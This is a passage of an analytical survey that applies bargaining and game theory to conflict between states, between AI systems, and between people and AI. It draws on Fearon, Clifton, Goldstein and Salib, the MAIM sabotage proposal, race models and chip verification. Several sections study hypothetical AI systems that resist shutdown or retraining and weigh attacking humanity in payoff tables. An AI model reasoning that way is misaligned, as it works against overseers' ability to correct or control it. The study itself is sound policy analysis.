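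Fully rational agents with the same information should make the same estimate of how a fight would go, so they can disagree only if at least one side knows something the other doesn't. Both would gain by sharing what they know, since that would reveal a deal they both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they don't share it because each side also wants a good deal for itself, which gives it reasons to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

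He gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much recent reforms had improved their own army. Sharing this information might have won concessions, but the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim of strength, and a convincing account of the war plan would have helped them defeat it.

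Two sides can also fight while agreeing exactly on who would probably win. Suppose both know that A would win 60 per cent of the time and that a fight would cost A 0.1, but only B knows its own cost. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this cost is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and A can expect

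0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

A therefore makes the larger demand, and there is a 40 per cent chance of war. If A's losses from fighting were greater than 0.2, it would do better to demand 0.7. A threat of heavier losses can thus prevent war by leading an opponent to demand less, even when the opponent is unsure how willing the other side is to fight.

B cannot solve the problem by announcing its cost of fighting, because it would claim the lower cost in either case. Fearon proves that in a game like this, costless announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warning more believable by taking costly steps, such as mobilizing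 troops, but these can also make war more likely.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides with no secrets can still fight if the balance of power is changing. Suppose that B could secure 0.4 of the prize in every period by fighting now. If it waits, A will become stronger, and B will have to accept 0.2 in every period after this one. The best A can do for B today is to give it the whole prize. With a discount factor of δ, fighting is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) to B, and accepting the offer is worth 1 + 0.2δ/(1 − δ). Fighting is better when

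0.4 > (1 − δ) + 0.2δ,

which means that δ is above 0.75. At 0.9, fighting is worth 4 to B and accepting is worth 2.8.

A would promise B more than 0.2 in later periods to avoid the war. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. A patient system is more likely to start a war here, although patience helped to keep the peace in the first section's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

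Peace is easier to keep when B's power declines gradually. Suppose that the amount B could secure by fighting fell from 0.4 to 0.34, then to 0.27 and then to 0.2, one step per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, A could avoid war by giving B 94, 97 and 90 per cent of the prize in the first three periods. A would still do better than by fighting, and B would do no worse. If the whole fall happened in one step, even all of one period's prize would not be enough to compensate B.

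German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would soon be much stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made them more willing to risk war. A state might likewise consider sabotaging a rival's AI project if it fears the project will soon make the rival much stronger.

A settlement can shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Computing power poses a similar problem for AI systems. If A uses its share of the pool to become more capable, a concession that satisfies it this year may put it in a position to demand more next year.

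An advantage in striking first can also leave the two sides with no stable settlement. Suppose A would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first, but only 45 per cent if B did, and fighting would do each side damage worth 10 per cent of what is in dispute. A would then attack unless a settlement gave it at least 65 per cent, and B would attack if A got more than 55 per cent. Repeated dealings do not help if a surprise attack permanently eliminates the victim. Fearon thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of possible deals than eliminate it. Europe's leaders strongly believed in the advantage of striking first in 1914, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

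These causes show where war is possible but do not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

### What more capable systems could avoid

Advanced AI systems might be better than states at proving what they know and keeping their promises. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton examines how much of the problem this would solve. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with broadly human abilities.) He adds clashing commitments and preferences that favour conflict to the causes Fearon identified, which are secrets and broken promises.

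| Cause of conflict | Example | Would reliable disclosure and commitment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A expects to win 80 per cent of the time, and B thinks A's chance is 50 per cent | Yes |
| Inability to commit | A will soon be stronger and cannot promise restraint | Yes |
| Miscoordination | A has bound itself to take at least 0.65, and B to give at most 0.6 | No |
| Preferences for conflict | Each side counts the other's losses as gains | No |

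In the example where only B knew its cost of fighting, announcing the cost did not prevent a fight, but being able to prove it would. If the cost was 0.1, B would show A the evidence and A would demand only 0.7. If B offered no evidence, A could infer that the cost was 0.3 and demand 0.9. B would accept either demand, so they would not fight.

Disclosing evidence fails when it would also expose a weakness, though programs that disclose information only on agreed conditions might avoid this problem. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let their rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

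He also gives reasons to expect trouble, especially early on. Designing a more transparent successor may take time, and a system that stopped to do so could fall behind its rivals. AI systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Even very advanced systems may be so complex that one's willingness to fight can be discovered only by simulating it, which would take a lot of computation.

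Perfect disclosure and commitment work in theory, but this is weak evidence that each step towards them would make AI systems safer. Partial progress could make matters worse, because an agent whose threats have become more believable may make more of them and end up carrying some out.

Commitments can also cause conflict that would not otherwise occur. In the table's example of miscoordination, A's demand for 0.65 and B's limit of 0.6 both fall within the original range of 0.5 to 0.7. Either would have been a good settlement, but each system bound itself before learning what the other had done, as in the commitment races of the previous section. Clifton proposes a second round of bargaining, similar to the renegotiation programs in that section, but it would help only if the systems' rules for that round were compatible.

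Preferences for conflict shrink the bargaining range. Suppose one side has a 60 per cent chance of victory and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. Without such preferences, both sides would accept any split that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7. If each side values a loss to its rival half as much as an equal gain to itself, the range shrinks to about 0.57–0.63. If each values the two equally, only a split of exactly 0.6 remains.

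A taste for gambling can eliminate the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side values half the prize at only a quarter of the whole, A needs about 0.71 of the prize to prefer peace and B needs about 0.55. These shares add up to more than the whole prize.

An AI system could become spiteful without anyone intending it. Clifton points out that when training selects agents by how well they score relative to their opponents, it can reward an agent for giving up some of its own score to reduce a rival's by more. An AI system that learns from people might also copy biases that those people would reject on reflection. Developers could look for training environments that reward such behaviour and remove them. This may be easier than teaching AI systems to bargain well in every situation, but it would not remove the other causes of conflict.

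### War between people and AI systems

Some of the most detailed work on these questions concerns conflict between AI systems and people. Totschnig argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025) that earlier writers neglected the possibility that an AI system might try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. Systems far weaker than humanity would pose little danger, and far stronger ones would have little to lose by fighting.

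Goldstein expects the two sides to find it unusually hard to judge who would win. An AI system's test scores cannot be converted into its chance of winning a war, and people and AI systems have never fought a war that either side could learn from. The fighting might happen mainly on computer networks, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in situations that differ from their training.

He acknowledges that a war being hard to predict does not prevent a deal unless the two sides also disagree about their chances of winning. He thinks they might disagree, because AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently, and because people who regard AI systems as tools may assume they cannot lose to them. On Fearon's strict definition of rationality, fully rational sides would not disagree for either reason, but real ones might. The more destructive they expect the war to be, the more they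 would have to disagree. If each side expected the war to do it damage worth 0.4 of the prize, their estimates of one side's chance of winning would have to differ by 80 percentage points to rule out every deal.

Goldstein's argument about shifting power is harder to answer. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, and they may increasingly help improve themselves. People might attack before an AI system became too strong to resist, and a system that expected this might attack first. Goldstein notes that sudden jumps in power are especially dangerous, citing later work by Fearon that found rational sides may be able to reach bargains during gradual changes.

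Goldstein's evidence for sudden jumps is weaker. It comes from models whose scores on some tests rose abruptly as developers trained them with more computation. He warns that test scores are a poor guide to the chance of winning a war, so an abrupt rise in scores may not mean an abrupt shift in power.

Some of the most obvious compromises would shift power. People might demand a reliable off-switch, and AI systems might demand the freedom to improve themselves. Either concession would weaken the side that made it in the next dispute, just as ceding islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 would have weakened Finland. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI systems improve, which would slow the shift in power, but an AI system that wanted to improve might see the limit as a reason to fight.

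Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Suppose that each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Human enemies have often relied on obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to spare in return for sparing ours, and the data centres they run on may be in human cities. He suggests giving them a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

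Not all of his arguments apply to a war between AI systems. Two AI systems might analyse evidence in similar ways, and each would have data centres that the other could agree to spare. But both could improve quickly, so either might fear being left behind.

### A payoff table for people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law would push people and capable AI systems towards war. The law treats an AI system as its developer's property. If the system pursued its own goals, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. The police and the courts would then support the company. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat each side as choosing between "attack", trying to disempower the other permanently, and "ignore", leaving it alone. The first number in each cell is the AI system's payoff.

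| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma multiplied by 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI system with legal penalties would not deter it, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can and so has nothing further to lose. Deterrence fails here for much the same reason it failed with Japan in 1941, when Japan had nothing to gain from restraint.

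They first consider protecting AI systems from the worst treatment, for example by banning their deletion, while still letting people make them work almost entirely for human purposes. In their example, a system that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The system prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. This peace is precarious because the system could gain by attacking if people became kinder and stopped exploiting it.

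The outcome also depends on the exact numbers. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the law would have to transfer at least 1,000 to the AI system to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave people with at most 2,999. People would do better by leaving the AI system alone, and it would then attack.

### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the winner would leave nobody to enforce it. But humans and AI systems could make many small deals, such as trading computing time for a new cancer treatment. Property rights matter because a payment in computing time is worth little if the developer can take it back. Both sides gain from each deal, and the expected gains from future deals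 give each a reason to keep the other alive.

Suppose that trade adds 300 to each side's payoff in every period of peace, and that both sides have a discount factor of 0.95. If trade continues indefinitely, it is worth 6,000 to each, which raises the value of peace to 9,000. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5,000, so peace becomes a Nash equilibrium.

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. With these numbers, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 20 per cent likely to do the same. Even with trade, each side needs some trust in the other, though less than it would without trade.

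AI systems may keep trading with people even after they become better at every kind of work. Suppose an AI system can do research worth 1,000 an hour, and a routine inspection takes it one hour but takes a person ten. The system gains by paying the person anything less than 1,000 for the inspection, so the person can earn nearly 100 an hour despite working ten times more slowly. This principle, called comparative advantage, guarantees that trade can benefit both sides, but the AI system might still gain more by taking people's land and energy.

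### Objections to the rights proposal

The payoff table describes a single round, but the proposed solution depends on trade over many rounds. If both sides expect trade to last only seven periods, it is worth about 1,810, which raises the value of peace to 4,810, still less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Even if trade is likely to last much longer, a side that foresees trade eventually becoming not worthwhile may want to attack first. For trade to prevent war, both sides must therefore expect large gains from it far into the future, when the balance of power will be hardest to predict.

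The table also assumes that a surprise attack always works. Suppose it succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves each side with 1,000, as in a mutual attack. Attacking a peaceful opponent is then worth 5,000s + 1,000(1 − s), which is less than the 3,000 from mutual peace when s is below 50 per cent. A reliable means of retaliation could thus make peace an equilibrium without trade. Salib and Goldstein justify using the Prisoner's Dilemma partly by arguing that it is the hardest case, and acknowledge that Chicken or a game of mutual trust might fit better.

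Treating people and AI systems as two players leaves out conflicts within each side. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a company gets the benefits of shutting down its system while everyone else bears much of the risk of retaliation. A shutdown could therefore be good for the company and bad for humanity, but the table gives all people a single payoff. On the AI side, they reply that the first AGI might exist as millions of identical copies acting as one and might discourage investment in others. If several rival systems emerged instead, one that traded peacefully with people might still face a threat from another that did not.

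The proposal is weakest when one side becomes much stronger than the other. Courts can protect an AI system's property, or protect people from the system, only while the other side is willing to obey them. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems because a system that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people. But AI systems may not stay moderately powerful, and payments in computing power could help them grow stronger. People who expected this might refuse to trade, or attack while they still could.

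## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that expects a rival to build a dominant AI system may also want to sabotage the project while it still can. If every state expected such sabotage, none might try to build a dominant system. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this expectation. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The players are states, which compete to build AI systems and threaten to sabotage those of their rivals.

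### How the threat would work

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a state with sole access to such AI could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might neutralize its rivals' nuclear arsenals. A promise to use the AI peacefully would not reassure those rivals. The developers might also lose control of the system, which would endanger every other country. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

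TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by the proposal's authors, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on data centres if China came close to superintelligence. It predicts that China or Russia would make similar threats if the United States came close. Russia has little chance of reaching superintelligence first, but it could still sabotage an American attempt.

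The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. If it saw a recursion coming, it could covertly degrade the training of new models, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make this ladder of responses known in advance and to discuss which activities would trigger a response. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they alarm rivals. Over time, inspections and devices that verify the location of AI chips could replace some of the spying.

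A threat that keeps a state from starting a recursion would be deterrence, while one that makes a state abandon a project already under way would be compellence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance deserves that description, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each side in a crisis could sincerely hold one of these views.

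### Whether anyone can see the trigger

A recursion could be harder to detect than a missile launch, which is visible from space. It would take place inside a data centre and might look from the outside much like any other heavy computation. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence could attack too early, and another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, points out that a sudden advance could catch states off guard.

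Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that a rival is running a recursion in 50 of 1,000 situations, and that spies report a recursion in 90 per cent of those 50 and in 10 per cent of the others. They will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that frightened states might attack on poor evidence anyway, but a declared policy of sabotage could make such attacks more likely, much as a sensitive warning system made accidental nuclear war more likely. Whether MAIM reduces the danger overall depends on how much states learn from its inspections and talks.

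States may also have little time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier warning signs if a recursion turned out to be faster. However, these projections concern something that has never happened. Full automation is also an awkward threshold, because a developer could keep a few people in nominal charge of research that AI systems mostly did themselves and claim that no recursion had begun.

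Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid, which may be because the threat worked or because no rival had enough reason to try. A blackout is also easy for both sides to recognize. It is safer for states to be unsure how a rival will respond to a visible act than to be unsure whether the act has occurred.

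The states must also share some beliefs about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can work only if governments already believe in it. A government must think its rivals see advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or a path to dominance, since otherwise it has no reason to expect sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that American and Chinese security analysts understand the stakes.

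Official statements in 2025 emphasized competition more than restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the American government's AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. They also cite a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that China's public statements and known investments did not show that it was racing to build AGI. A government that is not racing might easily overlook a rival's warning about which actions would count as racing.

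### Whether sabotage works and lasts

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against these threats would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

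Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the targets will stay this easy to attack. A government-backed project could have much better security, with AI systems finding and fixing weaknesses in its software. Even in wartime, states with advanced cyber capabilities have rarely carried out cyberattacks with very large effects. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a missile fired at the wrong data centre could start a nuclear war.

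Rehman and colleagues make a more basic objection. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state whose project is sabotaged loses the same thing, so it may as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100, that the project costs 10, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. Trying is worth

100 × (1 − s) − 10,

which is above zero unless s is at least 90 per cent. In the first section's example, a 13 per cent chance of punishment was enough, because punishment cost the attacker much more than a failed attack would have. Sabotage by itself only denies the prize. If a state that was stopped also lost 80 through sanctions or a wider conflict, the required chance would fall to 50 per cent.

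Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. It would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Rivals could then consider what they call "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would continue if it expected all this. Their answer thus depends on a penalty beyond losing the project, and the heaviest penalties are the most likely to lead to war.

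A state may hesitate to carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Suppose it would lose 100 if the rival built a dominant AI system, and that an attack would certainly stop the project but carry a 30 per cent chance of a war in which it would also lose 100. It should attack only if it thinks the rival is more than 30 per cent likely to succeed. Early in the project, when sabotage is easiest, it may put that likelihood nearer 5 per cent, so the threat is not credible. By the time the threat is credible, the project may be much better protected.

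MAIM's advocates and critics agree that sabotage would only delay a rival's AI project. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without giant data centres, which would leave no obvious building to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold back a dangerous project for some years while states build a more stable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value the extra time because researchers could use it to make AI systems safer. They also worry that governments in confrontation with each other would train AI systems to outmanoeuvre their enemies, and so encourage those systems to seek power.

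Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney object that the saboteur may be hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. This is true of a threat to destroy a project. But they also want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival cannot get that warning if it mistakes the sabotage for a software fault or blames another country.

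### After a rival has succeeded

If superintelligence gives its owner complete dominance, the loser cannot retaliate afterwards as a nuclear state could, so a threat has to work before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, saying that MAIM does not depend on retaliation and comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM would then be a plan for preventive attack, with deterrence as a hoped-for result.

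The leader might not become dominant. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a competitor might steal the leading model, and that very rapid development would make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. If the leader's advantage were limited, its rivals could still retaliate and ordinary deterrence might work. They would also have less reason to attack.

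*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner takes everything. In its formula for a nuclear first strike, given in the first section, the prize needed to justify an attack rises with the damage from retaliation. If an attack costs 1 and retaliation would do damage worth 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the rival, and 910 when the chance is 10 per cent.

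The paper finds no such restraint in a race to deploy AGI. Suppose that deploying costs I, and that the system is safe with probability π and causes a catastrophe otherwise. If it is safe, the state that deployed it gets a prize V and the other gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each of them D. The state that deploys first can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the state that waits can expect

−(1 − π)D.

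Both lines contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, which cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. With a 90 per cent chance of safety, a prize of 5, a cost of 1 and a catastrophic loss of 100, the first state expects a payoff of −6.5 and the other −10. Each would rather be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed the system.

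The table shows how large the prize has to be with these costs.

| Chance that the system is safe | Deploying beats letting the rival deploy | Deploying is worth the risk to the state that does it | Deploying is worth the risk to both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 12 | 23 |
| 50% | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 10% | 10 | 910 | 1,810 |

The paper calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state there deploys a system even though it expects to end up worse off as a result. The gap widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If a minor AI disaster convinced governments that the danger was greater than they had thought, that belief would therefore not slow the race.

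It might even speed up the race. Suppose that a state believes its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. Deploying first reduces the state's expected loss from a catastrophe by 10, which is more than the cost of deploying, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

These results assume that if a state waits, its rival will deploy. The paper defends this by treating the race as already under way. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r, and that nothing happens if it doesn't. In the example with a prize of 5, waiting is then worth −10r, so a state should deploy only if it thinks r is above 65 per cent. If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 96.5 per cent. A larger catastrophe does make states less willing to deploy once they have some hope that their rival will hold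 back too.

The paper leaves out sabotage, which might provide that hope. Suppose each state could stop the other's deployment with probability s, and a state that was stopped lost only the cost of deploying. The first state to deploy would then expect 4.5 × (1 − s) − 1 more than the state that waited, so it would hold back only if s were above about 78 per cent. As in the earlier example, sabotage that only denies the prize has to be very reliable to deter a rival.

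The paper proposes changing the payoffs instead, for example by requiring a state or company to deposit money before deploying a system and to forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the penalty would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, which nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still discourage hasty deployment, though two rival states would need someone they both trusted to hold the money.

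The states could also agree to share the prize. With a 90 per cent chance of safety, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for neither state to have a reason to deploy too early. The states could promise this in a treaty, but the winner would have to keep its word after becoming far stronger than the loser.

### When restraint could be stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, presents a model with a more hopeful result. Two countries each choose between a steady pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. If either hurries, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

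Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a country that keeps a steady pace has a 30 per cent chance of beating one that hurries. The table gives a country's average payoff.

| Shared cost of hurrying | Both steady | It hurries alone | Both hurry | Only its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 |
| 50 | 60 | 26 | 10 | −6 |

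When the shared cost is 10, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma and both hurry. When it is above 16, neither gains by hurrying alone, so both staying steady is a Nash equilibrium. Both hurrying is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to hurry does better by hurrying too. At a cost of 20, a country should stay steady only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will. At a cost of 50, it needs to be only about 32 per cent sure.

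Greater danger therefore helps in this model, because two countries that both keep a steady pace avoid the added danger. It does not help in the suicide region, where a state cannot avoid the danger by waiting because its rival deploys anyway. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also regard the race as a problem of trust rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, racing to build it invites war and loss of control, so states that care most about survival should prefer to cooperate.

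Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by starting with a Prisoner's Dilemma and lowering the payoffs of racing to reflect its dangers and the doubt that winning would bring dominance. A state then gets 3 if neither races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is no longer better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. With these payoffs, even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. Their case for restraint therefore depends on influencing what the rival does, and they discuss both deterrence and cooperation as ways to do this.

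Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each round that one country builds AGI. Until then, the countries earn money from lesser advances. In the table's first row, a country gains 6 by hurrying alone. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, and the chance of AGI is 10 per cent in each round, a steady pace is stable as long as it earns at least 0.67 more per round than hurrying alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more. An agreement that holds while AGI is distant can therefore break down as AGI gets close.

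It is unclear why a steady pace would earn more in the meantime, since a faster developer might sell better products. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to hurry forever once the other does. If AGI is also unlikely to arrive soon, it is enough that both countries earn more when both keep a steady pace than when both hurry.

A later RAND paper by Philip Root, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), includes sabotage among the choices. It models the United States and China as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. Root does find an equilibrium, but in it the states carry out sabotage,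 whereas MAIM's threat of sabotage is meant to make carrying it out unnecessary.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repetition, which can support cooperation in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The result changes only when Root includes dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others and systems that pursue the wrong goals. These dangers could give the two countries a reason to cooperate in preventing the spread of AGI. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, cooperation becomes possible when both sides have enough to fear from AGI itself.

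### Verifying an agreement

These arrangements would be easier to keep if each state could check what the other was doing. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the checks into AI chips. Each chip would have a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. A casing would disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

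Rival states would have to trust the design. They could develop it together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own checking processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Each side could also build the casings for the other's chips, since it would have a strong reason to make them hard to open.

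Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in 1,000 would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance would rise to about 95 per cent with 3,000 compromised devices and fall to 10 per cent with 100. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training project than a small violation. A single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model, so Aarne and Petrie also propose tracking chips after they leave the factory and relying on intelligence agencies to look for cheating.

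They conclude from their stability analysis that a comprehensive agreement of this kind could last under reasonable assumptions. The chips can reveal cheating, but other states have to respond to it, and much depends on that response. If inspectors detect a secret project 63 per cent of the time and sabotage then stops it 80 per cent of the time, the project fails in about half of all cases. In the earlier example, that was just enough to deter a state that would lose 80 on top of its project, but far too little to deter one that would lose only the project.

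Better information can also cause a crisis. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification would ease the race while both states were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time to be careful. Once one state came close, the other would see that too and might deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid defeat. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

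Other RAND researchers would rather make states less afraid of losing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, drawing on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A state that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough with its economy and weapons intact would have less reason to attack first.

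This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. A data centre that can withstand an attack helps its owner recover from sabotage, but it also protects an attempt at dominance. Nuclear states could protect their missiles while leaving their cities exposed. With AI, the same data centres might serve as a country's defence, a large part of its economy and its best chance of dominance. A rival could not easily tell which of these the owner was trying to protect.

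## Rival AI systems as checks on one another

Inspectors and spies may struggle to follow AI projects that move faster than people can. In his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul*, the science-fiction writer David Brin proposes leaving much of the monitoring to AI systems themselves. He argues that people should reward these systems for exposing one another's misconduct. The risk of exposure would deter each system, even if no human could follow what all of them were doing.

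### Why Brin trusts rivalry

Brin (2026) thinks that only accountability to rivals with similar powers has ever restrained thieves, kings and feudal lords. Modern societies set lawyer against lawyer and company against company, under rules meant to limit cheating. He counts markets, science, democracy, courts and sports as arenas for this kind of competition, though he admits that none of them works perfectly.

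He complains that most people imagine one of three futures for AI, each resembling an old political failure. In the first, a few companies or governments control the systems, much as feudal lords controlled their land. In the second, the systems copy themselves everywhere and cause chaos. In the third, they merge into a single despot. None of these futures contains separate rivals that could hold one another to account.

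Rivalry between AI systems would have two practical advantages over regulation. The systems would improve along with the rivals they monitored, and nobody would have to define every offence in advance.

The history supports a narrower claim than Brin's. A lawyer who loses a case cannot have the winner killed, because both are subject to police and courts. Rivalry among the powerful has also done little for outsiders. In the 1880s, European governments that distrusted one another still agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. Brin accepts part of this. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he imagines a lightly governing "overmind" that regulates the competition. His proposal therefore needs some authority above the rivals, and states under nuclear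 deterrence have no such authority above them.

### Identities, rewards and size

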